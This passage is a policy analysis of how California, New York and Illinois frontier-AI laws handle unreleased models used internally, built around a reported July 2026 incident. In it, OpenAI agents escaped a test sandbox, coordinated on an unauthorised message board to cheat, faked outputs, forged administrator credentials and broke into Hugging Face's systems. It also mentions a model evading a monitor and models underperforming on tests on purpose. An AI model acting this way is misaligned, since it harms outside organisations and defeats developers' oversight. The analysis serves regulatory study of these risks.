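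A regulator has to know whom to question, and Kwon and Casper see registration as a partial solution. California has no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

Registration makes little difference for the best-known AI companies, because everyone knows who they are. It would help more with, say, a trading firm with $2 billion in revenue that trained a general-purpose model for its own use and never sold access. Even then, the state would learn the firm's name but not how many models it had or what they could do.

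The table compares the duties most relevant to internal use. New York's and Illinois's apply from January 2027 unless it gives a later date.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework covering internal use | In force since January 2026 | Yes, and "in detail" | From 2028 |
| Company registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Alternative to filing summaries every three months | A reasonable schedule that the company sets | A reasonable schedule that the state office accepts | A reasonable schedule, probably with the agency's agreement |
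| Power to forward summaries | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| State's annual report | Incidents only, from 2027 | Incidents and anything else relevant to frontier model safety, from 2028 | Same subjects as New York, from 2029 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Special whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None | Safety staff |

The Illinois wording leaves unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to later updates. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads it as applying to the schedule, which would match New York's rule. A company that wanted to file once a year would then need to persuade officials in both states, even if California's agreement were not required.

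The first of New York's broader annual reports, due in 2028, could also state how many companies sent summaries and describe common problems, as long as it left out trade secrets and sensitive security details. California's act doesn't require its office to do the same.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

None of the duties so far gives an outsider the right to check what a company says about its internal models. Illinois will be the first state to change this. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. (California's bill once included audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them.)

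The auditor checks whether the company has complied with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. Morrison Foerster introduces these as safety audits of frontier models, which makes them sound broader than they are, because the act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe.

The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, although the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

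An auditor could check whether the company in the earlier example kept its promise to run a security test before more than 100 employees could use a new model. The auditor could ask for the access records, find the day the 101st employee got access, and see whether the test came first. The auditor could also compare the summaries the company sent to the state with the full assessments behind them. No official in California, New York or Illinois has a routine way to make either check.

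If the framework promised only that managers would use their judgment, the company would pass the audit as long as they had done so, whatever they decided. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which might reveal that it has mostly not put the framework into practice.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. The public could then learn for the first time that an auditor found the company breaking its own rules on internal use, but might not learn which model was involved.

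## Reporting incidents that involve unreleased models

California, New York and Illinois also require frontier developers to report the most serious incidents within days, whereas a yearly audit may reveal a problem long after it happened. The reporting duty applies whether or not the model has been released. California's act covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more" of a developer's frontier models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. New York's form will include the same question, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and so will Illinois's, according to Morrison Foerster.

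The incident-reporting duty in California's act is not limited to incidents after deployment, though one of the act's opening findings might suggest that it is, since it describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. The question about internal use would be odd if the duty had that limit. The duty also applies to smaller frontier developers.

The first major case came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models that were being tested internally broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

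### The four kinds of incident and the deadlines

Section 22757.11(d) defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
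4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

Only the provision on deception can apply before any harm occurs. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the company would not have to report the theft. Late amendments to the bill narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025.

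A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allow only 72 hours.

The reporting period can start earlier in Illinois and New York than in California. In Illinois, it starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's 72-hour period starts at the same point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's act refers only to "discovering" an incident, so a company still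 investigating could argue that it hadn't discovered one yet.

The public may learn nothing even if a company reports on time. CalMatters (2025) noted that nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request, and that companies may remove trade secrets from the versions that legislators and the governor see.

### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its live service. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know which model was responsible.

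Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Without being told to, agents running on the models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and went to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were involved in the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate their own agents, and they linked the agents to the attack the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report.

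Most of the damage occurred between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. Neither company reported any deaths or injuries.

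One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, though the test used a version with fewer safeguards. The other was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, and it was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI first described the research model as a "pre-release model", but clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model.

METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, including their written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the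 quality of its own investigation, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about both.

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents in training had begun leaving each other messages on a message board in mid-May and had reached the internet by 26 May. One team noticed some of these warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

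*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. In these cases too, AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. None of these events triggered California's law either.

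### The state's position

On 10 August, California lawmakers held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the attack, so the office's view may not be final. He could also be looking at other laws. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

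Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He later argued that SB 1047, his earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered the attack. In September he joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in calling for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

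### Did the attack meet any of the definitions?

The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control both require a death or bodily injury, so neither applies. OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days, and it would have had to file a report if anyone had been hurt as a result.

The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the kinds of conduct listed in the act's provision on catastrophic risk. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The act counts intangible property, so stolen code might add to the total, but nothing in either company's account suggests a loss near that size.

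The provision sets no minimum for the "harm" from a catastrophic risk, but that is a weak argument for counting small harms. A risk of losing a billion dollars has hardly materialised if the actual loss is a small fraction of that.

The best argument for a report relies on the act's deception provision. The agents forged administrator credentials, which gave them access that OpenAI's controls should have denied. They also tried to conceal their cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, although the fakes the investigators saw were tests and easy to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. The provision may still apply, because it covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls, which describes an aim rather than a result.

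It is less clear that the agents deceived their developer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to the software that scored the test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An official could reasonably decide that tricking a scoring program is not deception "against the frontier developer".

But a company running thousands of agents has to monitor them mostly with software. If fooling software never counted, the provision would cover very little. The forged credentials are better evidence than the faked outputs, because a login system is one of the company's controls, while a scoring program mainly measures a model's performance.

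The exclusion for evaluations is a smaller obstacle than some coverage suggested, including KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behavior here is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could hack the targets it gave them, and it says the agents' other actions were unintended.

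In another test that KQED describes, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. That escape was the purpose of the test, so the exclusion would cover any deception it involved. Mythos then went further than the researcher had asked, and the exclusion might not cover those additional actions.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act doesn't define this phrase or specify what to compare the risk with. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Agents that can take over part of a technology company's network might do far more damage to a hospital or a power company.

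On the other hand, these agents were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran its models with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The most alarming part of the attack was also the hacking rather than the deception, and the act requires the deception itself to demonstrate the higher risk.

A cautious company would have filed a report, and one can reasonably argue that OpenAI was required to. But the state's reading is also defensible, and a court could easily agree with it.

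A less famous incident may fit the provision better. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the attack, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a different model because the model had got around internal controls. In a separate case, the same model deliberately disguised its actions to evade a monitor, according to the Substack newsletter attacksurfaceai. Because the model was evading a monitor rather than a scoring program, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply if the model was doing ordinary work at the time. Here too, the episode would have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. That may be harder to show, since the newsletter describes the model's circumvention of controls as less severe than in the Hugging Face case.

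### Is a model in training already a frontier model?

OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June. On 25 July, it stopped all training of the one that attacked Hugging Face. The model may therefore have carried out the attack before its training was complete. This could matter because the reporting duty covers only frontier models, and the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

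Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a steady rate over 90 days. The company is a frontier developer from day 1, but the model passes 10^26 operations only on day 30. The model becomes a frontier model on day 90 if "was trained" means that training has finished, or on day 30 if it means only that the training so far has used enough computing.

Day 30 is the better answer. The act defines catastrophic risk to include risks from the "development" of a frontier model, which would make little sense if a model qualified only once development was over. Companies also often keep training models after release, so it can be hard to say when training has finished. But even on this reading, an incident on day 20 would not be reportable, however serious.

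This gap probably made no difference in July. A research model built on a large existing model could pass the threshold on its first day, because later training counts towards the total. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests it was well past the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a smaller role in the attack, was already a finished product.

### How soon officials could have known

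If the agents' behaviour had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered it. Its technical report offers several possible dates.

| Date of discovery in 2026 | Deadline under California's 15-day rule | Deadline under a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to agents using an improvised message board | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal service | 20 July | 8 July |
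| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Under a 72-hour rule, officials could have received a report before then, but only if the earlier events counted as incidents. Those events had caused no known injury and little harm outside OpenAI, so only the provision on deception could have covered them.

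A report would not by itself have stopped the tests. OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June that they did not need to halt the test then under way, and they resumed testing within two days of the problems on 5 July. But once OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, it told the public the next day, sooner than any of the three laws would have required it to tell the authorities.

### Whether New York or Illinois would have required a report

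Neither New York's nor Illinois's law was in force in July 2026, and the current texts would probably not have changed the result. New York's provision on deception has the same condition about materially increased catastrophic risk as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine also reports that Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as the other two states. If the attack had qualified under these laws, officials in New York and Illinois would have heard about it sooner.

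New York's original RAISE Act was much broader. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, the law's term for the most serious outcomes, even if it hadn't yet done so. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the example of a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested. The National Law Review gives another example, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

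The attack on Hugging Face fits both examples. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack showed that the models could cause critical harm, but nobody would have needed to prove an injury or an intention to deceive. Less than four months before the attack, the governor signed the New York State Senate's amending bill, which repealed this version.

### Which part of the law failed

On the state's reading, OpenAI did not have to report the attack because three of the law's four definitions of an incident require serious harm and the fourth, on deception, is narrow. The release trigger made no difference, since the reporting duty applies to unreleased models and one of the two models was already on sale. If OpenAI had released the research model to everyone in June, the attack would still have caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

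The release trigger also meant that OpenAI would never have owed the public a transparency report on the research model, because it never intended to release it. Outsiders had little chance of learning that the model existed until it had attacked someone. But a transparency report at the start of internal use would probably not have predicted the attack, since OpenAI's leaders missed the signs in May and June. To make OpenAI report the break-in, California would have needed a lower harm threshold or a broader provision on deception.

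## Proposals to change when disclosure duties begin

Even with a broader definition of an incident, officials would have to wait for something to go wrong. For them to learn about a model sooner, disclosure duties must begin before release and without an incident. Lawmakers in California and Congress proposed several ways to do this in 2026, and Anthropic tried waiting periods of its own. Most of these ideas give up some advantages of the present rule.

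### The case for keeping release as the trigger

The date of a public release is widely known, so anyone can check whether a transparency report appeared by then. Access for a single partner is harder to see, as the dispute over Mythos Preview showed. Most triggers before release depend on events inside the company, so officials would have to trust the company's account or get the right to inspect its records.

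The number of people who can misuse a model also jumps at release. A report published at release reaches customers when they are deciding whether to use the model, and it describes the version they will get. A report on an unfinished model might be wrong within weeks.

Tying disclosure to release also keeps paperwork out of research. A company that trains 40 experimental versions in a year and releases three would write three reports. If every trained version needed a report, it would write 40, mostly about models nobody would use again, and this would probably occupy some of the safety staff who should be testing the next model. If the reports were public, they would also weaken the protection against theft that secrecy provides.

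Lawmakers also have a reason to move slowly. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which writing rules too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws.

A report due at release provides no evidence about a model that its developer never releases. The arguments for waiting until release are strong for a detailed public report on a product. They are much weaker as a reason to tell nobody at all, since a short confidential notice would take little effort and would not help a thief as long as the state kept it secure.

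### A model that its developer never releases

To test the alternatives, suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier timeline, trains a second model, Wren, purely for its own research.

Larkfield trains Wren from 1 March to 19 May 2027, using 2 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over the 80 days. On 24 May, 20 researchers begin using Wren to write and run experiments, with 100 copies working at a time. On 8 June, Larkfield opens it to 400 staff and runs 2,000 copies continuously. It also keeps tuning Wren, adding 10^23 operations of training every day. Nobody outside the company gets access.

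The table shows when each kind of trigger would first apply. The thresholds for staff use and test scores are invented.

| What starts the duty | First date | What would start it again |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Never | Nothing |
| Training passes 10^26 operations | 9 April | Another 10^26 operations |
| Staff use passes 10^23 operations | 18 June | Another 10^23 operations, about every 12 days |
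| Wren does AI research or can start training runs | 24 May | A new kind of work or access |
| Wren scores 70 on a test of research skill | 28 June | A higher threshold |
| The end of each quarter, for models in internal use | 30 June | 30 September |
| An assessment is due before internal use | By 24 May | Depends on what counts as a new model |

### Training computing

Lawmakers could most easily start a duty when training passes a set amount of computing, since the state laws already use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The EU's early notice works similarly. Larkfield trains Wren with 2.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it can predict weeks ahead that the model will pass the threshold on day 40.

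An official could probably detect a large understatement by comparing Larkfield's figure with its cloud bills, or with the number of chips it owns and the electricity they use. It would be harder to detect a company that avoided the threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill with far less computing. The law would have to specify whether the large model's training counts toward the threshold.

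A notice of this kind takes little effort, but it would come on 9 April, when nobody has used Wren and Larkfield knows little about what it can do. After that, the daily tuning would take 1,000 days to add another 10^26 operations. In one year it would add only 18% to Wren's total, though Wren might have become far better at research by then. The amount of computing used in training is therefore a good reason to notify officials that a model exists, but it does not reliably show when they need a report on its risks.

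### The computing that staff use

A law could instead measure how much the company runs the model. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per model weight, so if Wren has 500 billion weights, each token takes about 10^12 operations. At 50 tokens a second, 2,000 copies generate 8.64 billion tokens a day, which takes 8.64 × 10^21 operations.

At that rate, Wren would need about 32 years to reach 10^26 operations, so lawmakers could not simply reuse the training threshold. If the threshold were 10^23 operations, the 15-day pilot would reach about 6% of it, and Larkfield would pass it on the eleventh day of wide use.

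Unlike a headcount, this measure would cover a small team that runs thousands of copies of a model. It would also exclude idle experiments. Developers have to divide scarce chips among their teams, so they probably already keep most of the necessary records, which an auditor could check.

A computing threshold measures the amount of work, but some of the worst harms need very little. An agent with the right passwords could copy a model's weights without writing much text. Larkfield could also move its staff to a version of Wren a tenth of the size and get ten times as much text for the same amount of computing. Ordinary progress would also make the threshold less strict. If models needed a third as much computing each year for the same work, a fixed limit would allow three times as much work after one year.

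### The model's work, access and safeguards

Under a functional test, the disclosure duty would depend on what the company lets the model do, regardless of size. The duty could begin when a model does consequential work such as AI research, when it can access sensitive systems such as private code or training clusters, or when staff run it with fewer safeguards than customers get.

Wren would meet the test on its first day with the 20 researchers. That seems right, because sabotage requires access and insiders can misuse a model more easily without safeguards. The test also works better for daily tuning than a count of operations does. If Larkfield lets Wren change the company's code without human review in September, a second report would make sense then, even if Wren has had little training since June.

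The word "consequential" could cause as many arguments as "extensively" does in the present laws. Access is easier to check, because someone has to grant it and the company's systems usually record when. Larkfield might still get around the rule by having Wren only suggest commands for an older agent to carry out, or by describing months of real experiments as testing.

The burden of these proposals depends on their exemptions. Companies use helpful-only models for many short tests, and requiring a notice for each would overwhelm officials with paperwork. Lawmakers could exempt short tests in isolated environments, but the July attack began in such an environment. A single notice covering a whole testing programme might be a better compromise.

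### Capability thresholds

The disclosure duty could begin when a model becomes dangerous enough. This would exempt weak models and could target a particular concern, such as a model that can replace research staff, but it would depend on the company discovering that its model had crossed the threshold.

Suppose Wren scores 60 on Larkfield's test of research skill on 19 May, and tuning adds a quarter of a point a day. Wren would reach 70, the score that triggers disclosure, on 28 June. If Larkfield tests monthly, Wren scores 67.75 in June, and the company finds out that it has reached 70 on 19 July, three weeks late. If Larkfield tests every three months, it finds out 52 days late. The law would therefore have to set how often companies test as well as the score that triggers disclosure.

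Companies could delay the disclosure duty by testing less often or by testing models without the tools their researchers use. A misaligned model could also do badly on the tests on purpose. Even an honest company might run out of useful tests, as Anthropic largely had by August 2026.

Outside evaluators could run the tests, though good tests require time and access. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by outside evaluators, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Capability thresholds are more promising as a reason to demand extra detail about a model officials already know about.

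### Fixed dates

With a fixed reporting calendar, nobody has to decide which event triggers disclosure, or which version of a model is new when it changes every day. Larkfield would report on 30 June and every three months after that, describing all the models its staff had used and how they had changed.

A missing report is obvious if every company must file, even when it has nothing to report. California does not require this for its confidential summaries. A company could not hide a model by pausing its use around the filing date if the report had to cover the whole quarter.

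The drawback is that Larkfield's first report would come 37 days after the researchers started, and a problem could spread widely in that time. Monthly reports would cut the delay to a week in this case, but would triple the number of filings, many of them about uneventful months.

### An assessment before internal use

Of these options, only a required assessment makes the company look for danger before staff rely on the model. Larkfield would have to finish it by 24 May. An auditor could compare the date of the assessment with the first entry in the access logs.

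Larkfield could most easily avoid the rule by saying that internal use had not begun. When staff try out provisional versions during late training, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6, it is hard to pick the day when evaluation becomes ordinary use. A company could also rush its assessment and find nothing. The law would need a minimum standard for assessments, or an outsider able to reject poor ones.

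Daily tuning makes the rule harder to apply. If every version of Wren needed a 14-day assessment before staff could use it, they would be two weeks behind, and Larkfield would have 14 assessments running at once. Even a one-day assessment would leave staff at least a day behind. Exempting small changes would remove most of this burden, but many small changes can add up to a very different model. It would be more practical to require a new assessment every few months and whenever Wren gained important new access.

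No single trigger works well for Wren. A short notice when training passed 10^26 operations, an assessment before the researchers got access, and a quarterly update would together cover most of the gaps. All three would be useful to the state even if they were not made public.

### Anthropic's waiting periods

Lawmakers considering a review that models must pass before internal use can look at two small trials by Anthropic. The first was the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, which was followed by six weeks of internal use. One day is enough to run automated tests and look for obvious bad behaviour, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

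On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will experiment with a longer wait of 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI systems more capable). If a model were used internally for six weeks before release, the wait would take up a third of that period.

The longer wait applies only to capabilities research, where a head start matters most. It may be hard to enforce even inside the company, because a better training method can serve both safety and capabilities research. The policy's effect also depends heavily on which models count as new. If Larkfield adopted the policy and started the wait on 24 May, its researchers could use Wren for capabilities work from 7 June. The versions it made every day afterwards might face no wait if they didn't count as new models.

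These measures are voluntary, and Anthropic can change them. Their value as evidence will depend on what the company publishes. A legal waiting period becomes easier to defend if 14 days of testing often reveals problems that one day would have missed, but a shorter assessment may be enough if the extra days reveal nothing more. Anthropic will also know better than anyone how much research the wait delayed, though it has a commercial interest in the answer.

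### OpenAI, Scott Wiener and the Carnegie report

OpenAI published its request to change SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while they are still being trained or evaluated. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

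OpenAI would start these duties early but define the incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could defeat another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. Nobody would have to be hurt first, and the attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. But the definition would seem to leave out a case in which Wren poisoned the training data of Larkfield's next model, because no outside organisation's security would have failed. It would also seem to leave out a model that deceived its own developer's monitors, as one of OpenAI's did in a separate case that summer.

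The request would therefore help more with the last emergency than with internal use in general. Larkfield would have to monitor Wren from the start of training, but if Wren never attacked an outsider, the state would not learn from the monitoring alone that Wren existed.

Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener thinks the governor made a mistake in vetoing the more ambitious SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, so Larkfield would have had to comply before 1 March. Starting that early would avoid arguments about when internal use begins. But the duties were mainly to take precautions, and they would not automatically have given officials a current account of what Wren was doing in September.

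Singer and colleagues want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call their approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the internal-use summaries.

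Their approach fits a duty that starts before release, because officials can't verify claims about models they have never heard of. It also suggests that fixed reports and short notices, which need much less expertise, could come before a capability threshold. A threshold would be of little use until the state, or evaluators it trusts, could test whether a model had crossed it.

### California's new bills

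Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who led the hearing on the OpenAI attack, introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, on 7 December 2026. Its co-sponsors are two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI. Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend California's rules to more companies and to model development.

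AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The California Legislature has so far required developers to summarize such assessments of internal use, but not to conduct them. If the summary requirement stays in place, AB 1 would ensure that developers have assessments to summarize.

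Larkfield would have to assess Wren by 24 May and would probably send its summary within three months. State-assigned evaluators working inside large developers could see the problem sooner. If they could see the access logs, they would also make it harder for a company to pass off real work as testing. Whether the bill covers daily tuning will depend on when it requires a new assessment.

AB 1 would also define large companies by their annual spending on frontier AI research and development (more than $100 million) rather than their revenue (more than $500 million). A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would then face the heavier duties, while a profitable trading firm that trained one frontier model for $60 million might escape them.

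Bauer-Kahan's office says AB 1 would make developers report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to contain an incident or disclose information about it. AB 1 is still a proposal, at the start of a two-year session.

Senator Josh Becker introduced another bill the same day, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. It would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified figures on how they divide their computing between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers (Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). It would also limit the computing they could use to build more capable systems.

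Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the computing limits every quarter. The office could also delay or restrict internal use of models that automate AI research, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options.

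The office would learn little about any one model from the monthly figures. Running Wren's 2,000 copies for a day takes about 0.35% of the operations Larkfield used in a day of Wren's main training, so the copies could go unnoticed in the total for research. The power to delay internal use matters more, but to use it the office would need to know that Wren existed and could automate research. AB 1's assessments and evaluators could supply that information, so the two bills would work better together.

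KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says a package introduced that day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns. A moratorium would require a way to recognise self-improving AI inside a company, which raises the same problems as a capability threshold.

### Federal bills and state law

Congress could override these state proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that it would apply to laws related to AI development.

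That choice matters for internal use because a rule about a model that a company uses to build its next model is easier to describe as a law on AI development than a rule about a chatbot on sale is. The draft could therefore block the duties that would cover Wren.

In return, the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the plan within hours. The audit dates would not depend on a model's release, but a model's whole period of internal use could easily fall between two audits. Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act ties its public report to deployment, much as California does.

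Senators were negotiating a different plan in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

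A duty to answer requests has an advantage over the other triggers because an official could ask about any model at any time. It would also require nothing of companies until someone asked. But a secretary who had never heard of Wren could only ask a general question, and Larkfield might give a general answer. Requests would therefore work best alongside some kind of regular notice.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, and would create emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could keep stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

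Maloy said companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use". If "wide use" meant use by the public, the duty would never apply to Wren. If it included 2,000 copies working inside Larkfield, the duty would begin by 8 June. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, so they had time to define the term.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November elections could bring a national standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that a possible federal bill is drawing on the core elements of those laws, and that the same elements appear in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

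Laws modeled on the state laws could copy their release trigger along with their better features. For a model like Wren, the worst result would be a federal law that kept this trigger, created no duty of its own for internal use and overrode the state laws. California's confidential summaries could then end, and Larkfield might not have to tell any American official that Wren existed.

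## What a report on internal use should contain and who could check it

Even if a law required Larkfield, the invented developer, to report on its internal model Wren by 24 May, officials could receive a report with little in it. California, New York and Illinois don't specify what a summary of internal use must contain, and under the EU's Code of Practice the company need only describe how it has used the model. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to fill this gap. In April, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a guide to reporting the risks of internal use. Charnock and colleagues, at the research programme MATS, drew up a list of questions for developers to answer. Both proposals go beyond what the laws require, so following them would be voluntary unless a regulator adopted them.

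### A safety case for internal use

Delaney and colleagues want each report to make a safety case, a structured argument that using the model inside the company is acceptably safe. The company has to consider both a model that does harm on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. In each case it can try to show that the model or person lacks the means, motive or opportunity to do serious harm. Harm requires all three, so one strong argument would be enough in principle, but Delaney and colleagues ask for evidence on all three in case one argument is wrong.

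Evidence about a model's means includes test scores and its performance on real work. A company could report what share of its own programming tasks the model can complete, or how its spending on running models for research compares with its researchers' salaries. It would also report how well the model can hide its actions. Staff can catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out, but this works less well if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there. Anthropic has accidentally trained models this way at least twice, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

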